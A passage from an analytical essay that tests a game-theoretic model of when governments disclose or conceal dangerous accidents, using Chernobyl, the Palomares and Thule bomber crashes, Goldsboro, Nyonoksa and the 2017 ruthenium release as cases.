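The Soviet Union also concealed an accident from which a rival could have learned little of military value. A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the neighbouring town the next afternoon but told neither the rest of the country nor foreign governments. On 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away found radioactive dust that had not come from their own reactors. That evening, after Sweden made enquiries, the Soviet news agency published a few sentences about an accident. Poland, relying on its own measurements, began giving children iodine on 29 April, although iodine works best when taken before the radioactive cloud arrives.

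Local managers at Chernobyl had at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact. Officials also feared panic, and the Soviet nuclear industry was secretive by habit, partly because it had grown out of the weapons programme. None of these reasons for delay depended on keeping information from a rival. If Chernobyl had been a military reactor, historians might well have attributed the same delay to military secrecy.

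Concealment is therefore weak evidence that a rival could have exploited an accident. Suppose a government hides nine in ten of the accidents a rival could exploit and six in ten of the others. If an outsider thinks the two types are equally likely, learning that the government hid an accident should raise the outsider's estimate that a rival could have exploited it from 50 to only 60 per cent.

How long a government keeps a secret may be more informative. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident within three days and explained it in detail to foreign experts in Vienna that August, whereas it never admitted the leak at Sverdlovsk. But Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and the Soviet leadership had changed between the two accidents. Soviet representatives in Vienna also blamed the operators and played down a design fault that could make the reactor's power rise briefly when operators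 pushed in the control rods to shut it down. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had revealed serious weaknesses in this type of reactor, but the authorities concealed it and did not pass the lessons on properly to the other stations, which may have helped to cause the Chernobyl accident.

### Hydrogen bombs over a Spanish village

On 17 January 1966, an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling over the Spanish coast. Seven of the eleven airmen died. Three bombs fell around Palomares, a farming village of about 2,000 people, and the conventional explosives in two of them went off, contaminating 490 acres with plutonium. The fourth fell into the sea.

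Plutonium dust is most dangerous when people inhale it, so the villagers needed to know about it. The Soviet Union already knew that American bombers flew with hydrogen bombs aboard, but a full account would have revealed that one was lying on the seabed in waters Soviet ships could reach.

The United States warned the Spanish government on the day of the Palomares accident. *Palomares Summary Report* (Place, Cobb and Defferding, 1975) describes how the American ambassador went to the Foreign Office and a general called on the chief of the Spanish staff. The public had to wait because American policy was neither to confirm nor deny where nuclear weapons were. Unredacted's *Nuclear weapons accidents simply a fact of life* (2013) describes press officers who spoke of "the thing that is not a bomb".

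Secrecy soon failed. Villagers had watched the burning wreckage fall, and fishing boats had picked up three of the survivors. Earl Wilson, who ran the American information service in Madrid, told ADST, which records diplomats' memories, that the American military kept reporters out. But an informant for the Associated Press found one of the village's two telephones and called the agency's Madrid bureau. The bureau told Wilson, who told the ambassador. For the first day or two, the American embassy got its news of the accident from the press. The Franco government seized foreign newspapers, but independent radio stations broadcast the story anyway. Abreu-Colombri (2024), in *La Comunicación Dictatorial del Riesgo*, concludes that concealment tends to make such scandals bigger.

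The United States admitted within days that the bomber had been carrying nuclear weapons, and in early March that one was missing. By then hundreds of Americans were camped at the village, and a fleet was at work offshore. Moran (2009) calls the search the largest salvage effort in American naval history. No government could have hidden it, so by March the United States had little left to protect by staying silent.

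People also didn't believe official reassurances. On 8 March, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ambassador and a Spanish minister swam in the sea in front of the international press to prove that the water was safe. When the navy recovered the bomb in April, Wilson and others persuaded the Pentagon to let photographers see it, despite the usual secrecy, so that people would believe the United States had it back. Brookings' *The Palomares Broken Arrow, January 1966* notes that one of the photographs was among the first ever published of an American hydrogen bomb.

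The largest known setback for the United States came when Spain, the ally it had warned, refused to let American nuclear flights resume over its territory. Peru's largest losses after it reported cholera likewise came from its neighbours' bans.

Governments can admit an accident without revealing its most sensitive parts. Two years later, another B-52 crashed near the American air base at Thule in Greenland, a Danish territory, and its four bombs broke up on the ice. The United States announced the crash. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* shows that it did not disclose that the bomber had been secretly watching over the radar station that would give warning of a Soviet missile attack. It also did not reveal that a Danish prime minister had quietly accepted nuclear weapons in Greenland.

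### How well the model fits

| Accident | In danger | What a rival could have learned | Official account | Could silence have lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | People downwind | A banned weapons programme | False for 13 years | In part |
| Kursk | The 23 survivors | Details of a missile submarine | Sinking after two days, deaths after ten | No |
| Nyonoksa | Hospital staff, nearby towns | The failure of a secret weapon | Partial and changing | No |
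| Chernobyl | Much of Europe | Little of military use | After almost three days | No |
| Palomares | The village | Where a hydrogen bomb lay | To Spain that day, to the public in stages | No |

The United States had no hope of keeping the Palomares accident secret, so the case is weak evidence of what it would have done if it had had a choice. The case seems to fit the prediction that states report their most serious accidents, but it fits the variant of the model in which hiding is less worthwhile because a rival may find out anyway.

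Sverdlovsk contradicts the prediction if severity means the number of deaths, but in the model severity means how much the sender gains by issuing a warning. The Soviet authorities could treat patients and vaccinate a district without mentioning the laboratory, so telling the truth would have helped less than the death toll suggests. The exposure cost was also very high, and in the worked model Orland hides even its worst accidents once that cost is ten or more. Sverdlovsk fits the model with a cost that high, but so would almost any concealed accident if the analyst can choose the cost afterwards.

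The Kursk and Chernobyl fit the model poorly because in both cases the government kept quiet at first and then gave way. The model offers Orland only a report or silence. Suppose it can also wait, and report late if the accident leaks, which happens one time in four. By then the warning is worth only half as much, and Varn exploits the leak whatever Orland does. Waiting brings Orland an average of

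¼ × (5s − 6)

and reporting at once brings it 10s − 6. Orland waits after accidents from 0.3 up to about 0.51, and a quarter of those end in a late confession. This reproduces the Soviet and Russian behaviour but not its place on the scale, since Chernobyl was about as bad as a reactor accident can be. It also needs an exposure cost that Chernobyl lacked. Fear of blame could take its place, and for the public it would look much the same.

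The Nyonoksa accident, which killed five people and released a short burst of radiation, is the closest of these cases to an accident of middling severity. Russia admitted the explosion, which Norwegian instruments had detected, but said as little as possible about the weapon. A model in which a state either reports an accident or stays silent doesn't account for this partial disclosure. Russia's response looks more like a coarse notice that the state wrote itself and revised whenever outsiders learned more.

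The American rule on nuclear accidents is a better test than any single case because it applied to all of them. Reese explains in *DoD nuclear mishaps* that the government might or might not divulge the presence of a weapon, "depending on the possibility of public hazard or alarm". When the government later published summaries of the accidents, it would not say where those overseas had happened, except for Palomares and Thule, the only two accidents that had spread nuclear material widely.

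Under this rule, the worst accidents are disclosed, as the model predicts, but minor ones stay hidden, which the model does not predict. This may be because the location of every nuclear weapon was secret, so reporting even a harmless accident would have revealed something. In the model, that would put K, the severity at which a report becomes worth exploiting, close to zero, and accidents would be hidden from near the bottom of the scale up to C/a. But concern about public alarm was a reason both to disclose accidents and to hide them, so the rule doesn't show that officials were thinking only of the Soviet Union.

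### Accidents that nobody knows about

These accidents are a poor sample because they all became public, which excludes any that a state successfully hid.

Suppose a government reports nothing voluntarily, and admits an accident only once outsiders have discovered it. Suppose also that the chance of discovery equals the severity, so that outsiders discover nine in ten accidents of severity 0.9 but only one in ten of severity 0.1. Out of 100 accidents spread evenly over the scale, the public would learn of these:

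| Severity | Accidents | Known to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30 | 4 or 5 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30 | 13 or 14 |
| Above 0.6 | 40 | 32 |

Even if a government had never issued a voluntary warning, a historian who looked only at known accidents would find that it had usually admitted its worst disasters. That matches half of the worked model's predictions. Under the model, states also report minor accidents, which a government that never warns voluntarily would not do. But few people write histories of harmless accidents, whether or not anyone announced them at the time.

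Sometimes outsiders detect an accident that no government admits. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear reactors. The levels they measured were harmless, but those within a few kilometres of the source might have endangered people. Most suspicion fell on Russia, which denied any accident that could have caused the release. Without an admission, it is hard to know how severe the accident was or what a report would have revealed.

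An accident can also be public while the most important fact about it stays secret. In January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The crash made the news immediately, but the public learned only in 2013, from a declassified memorandum, that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of the bombs from exploding. According to a National Security Archive document collection, studies in the mid-1970s found four nuclear weapons systems that needed urgent review because they might detonate by accident. Before 2013, a historian would have counted Goldsboro as an accident that the government had reported.

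Internal records offer a way round the problem, because officials compile them whether or not the public hears of an accident. One example is the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, a classified 225-page American register from the 1960s. It collected reports from the armed forces, civilian organisations and contractors, for commanders and others responsible for the weapons. Researchers could grade each entry by the danger it posed and by what the Soviet Union could have learned from it, then check which accidents the government announced at the time. If the model is right, the government should have kept quiet about accidents where the danger to others was small compared with what a report would have revealed. The result would apply to one government, in a period when it could expect journalists to investigate. A Soviet equivalent of the register,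 if there was one, may be unavailable, like Sverdlovsk's hospital records.
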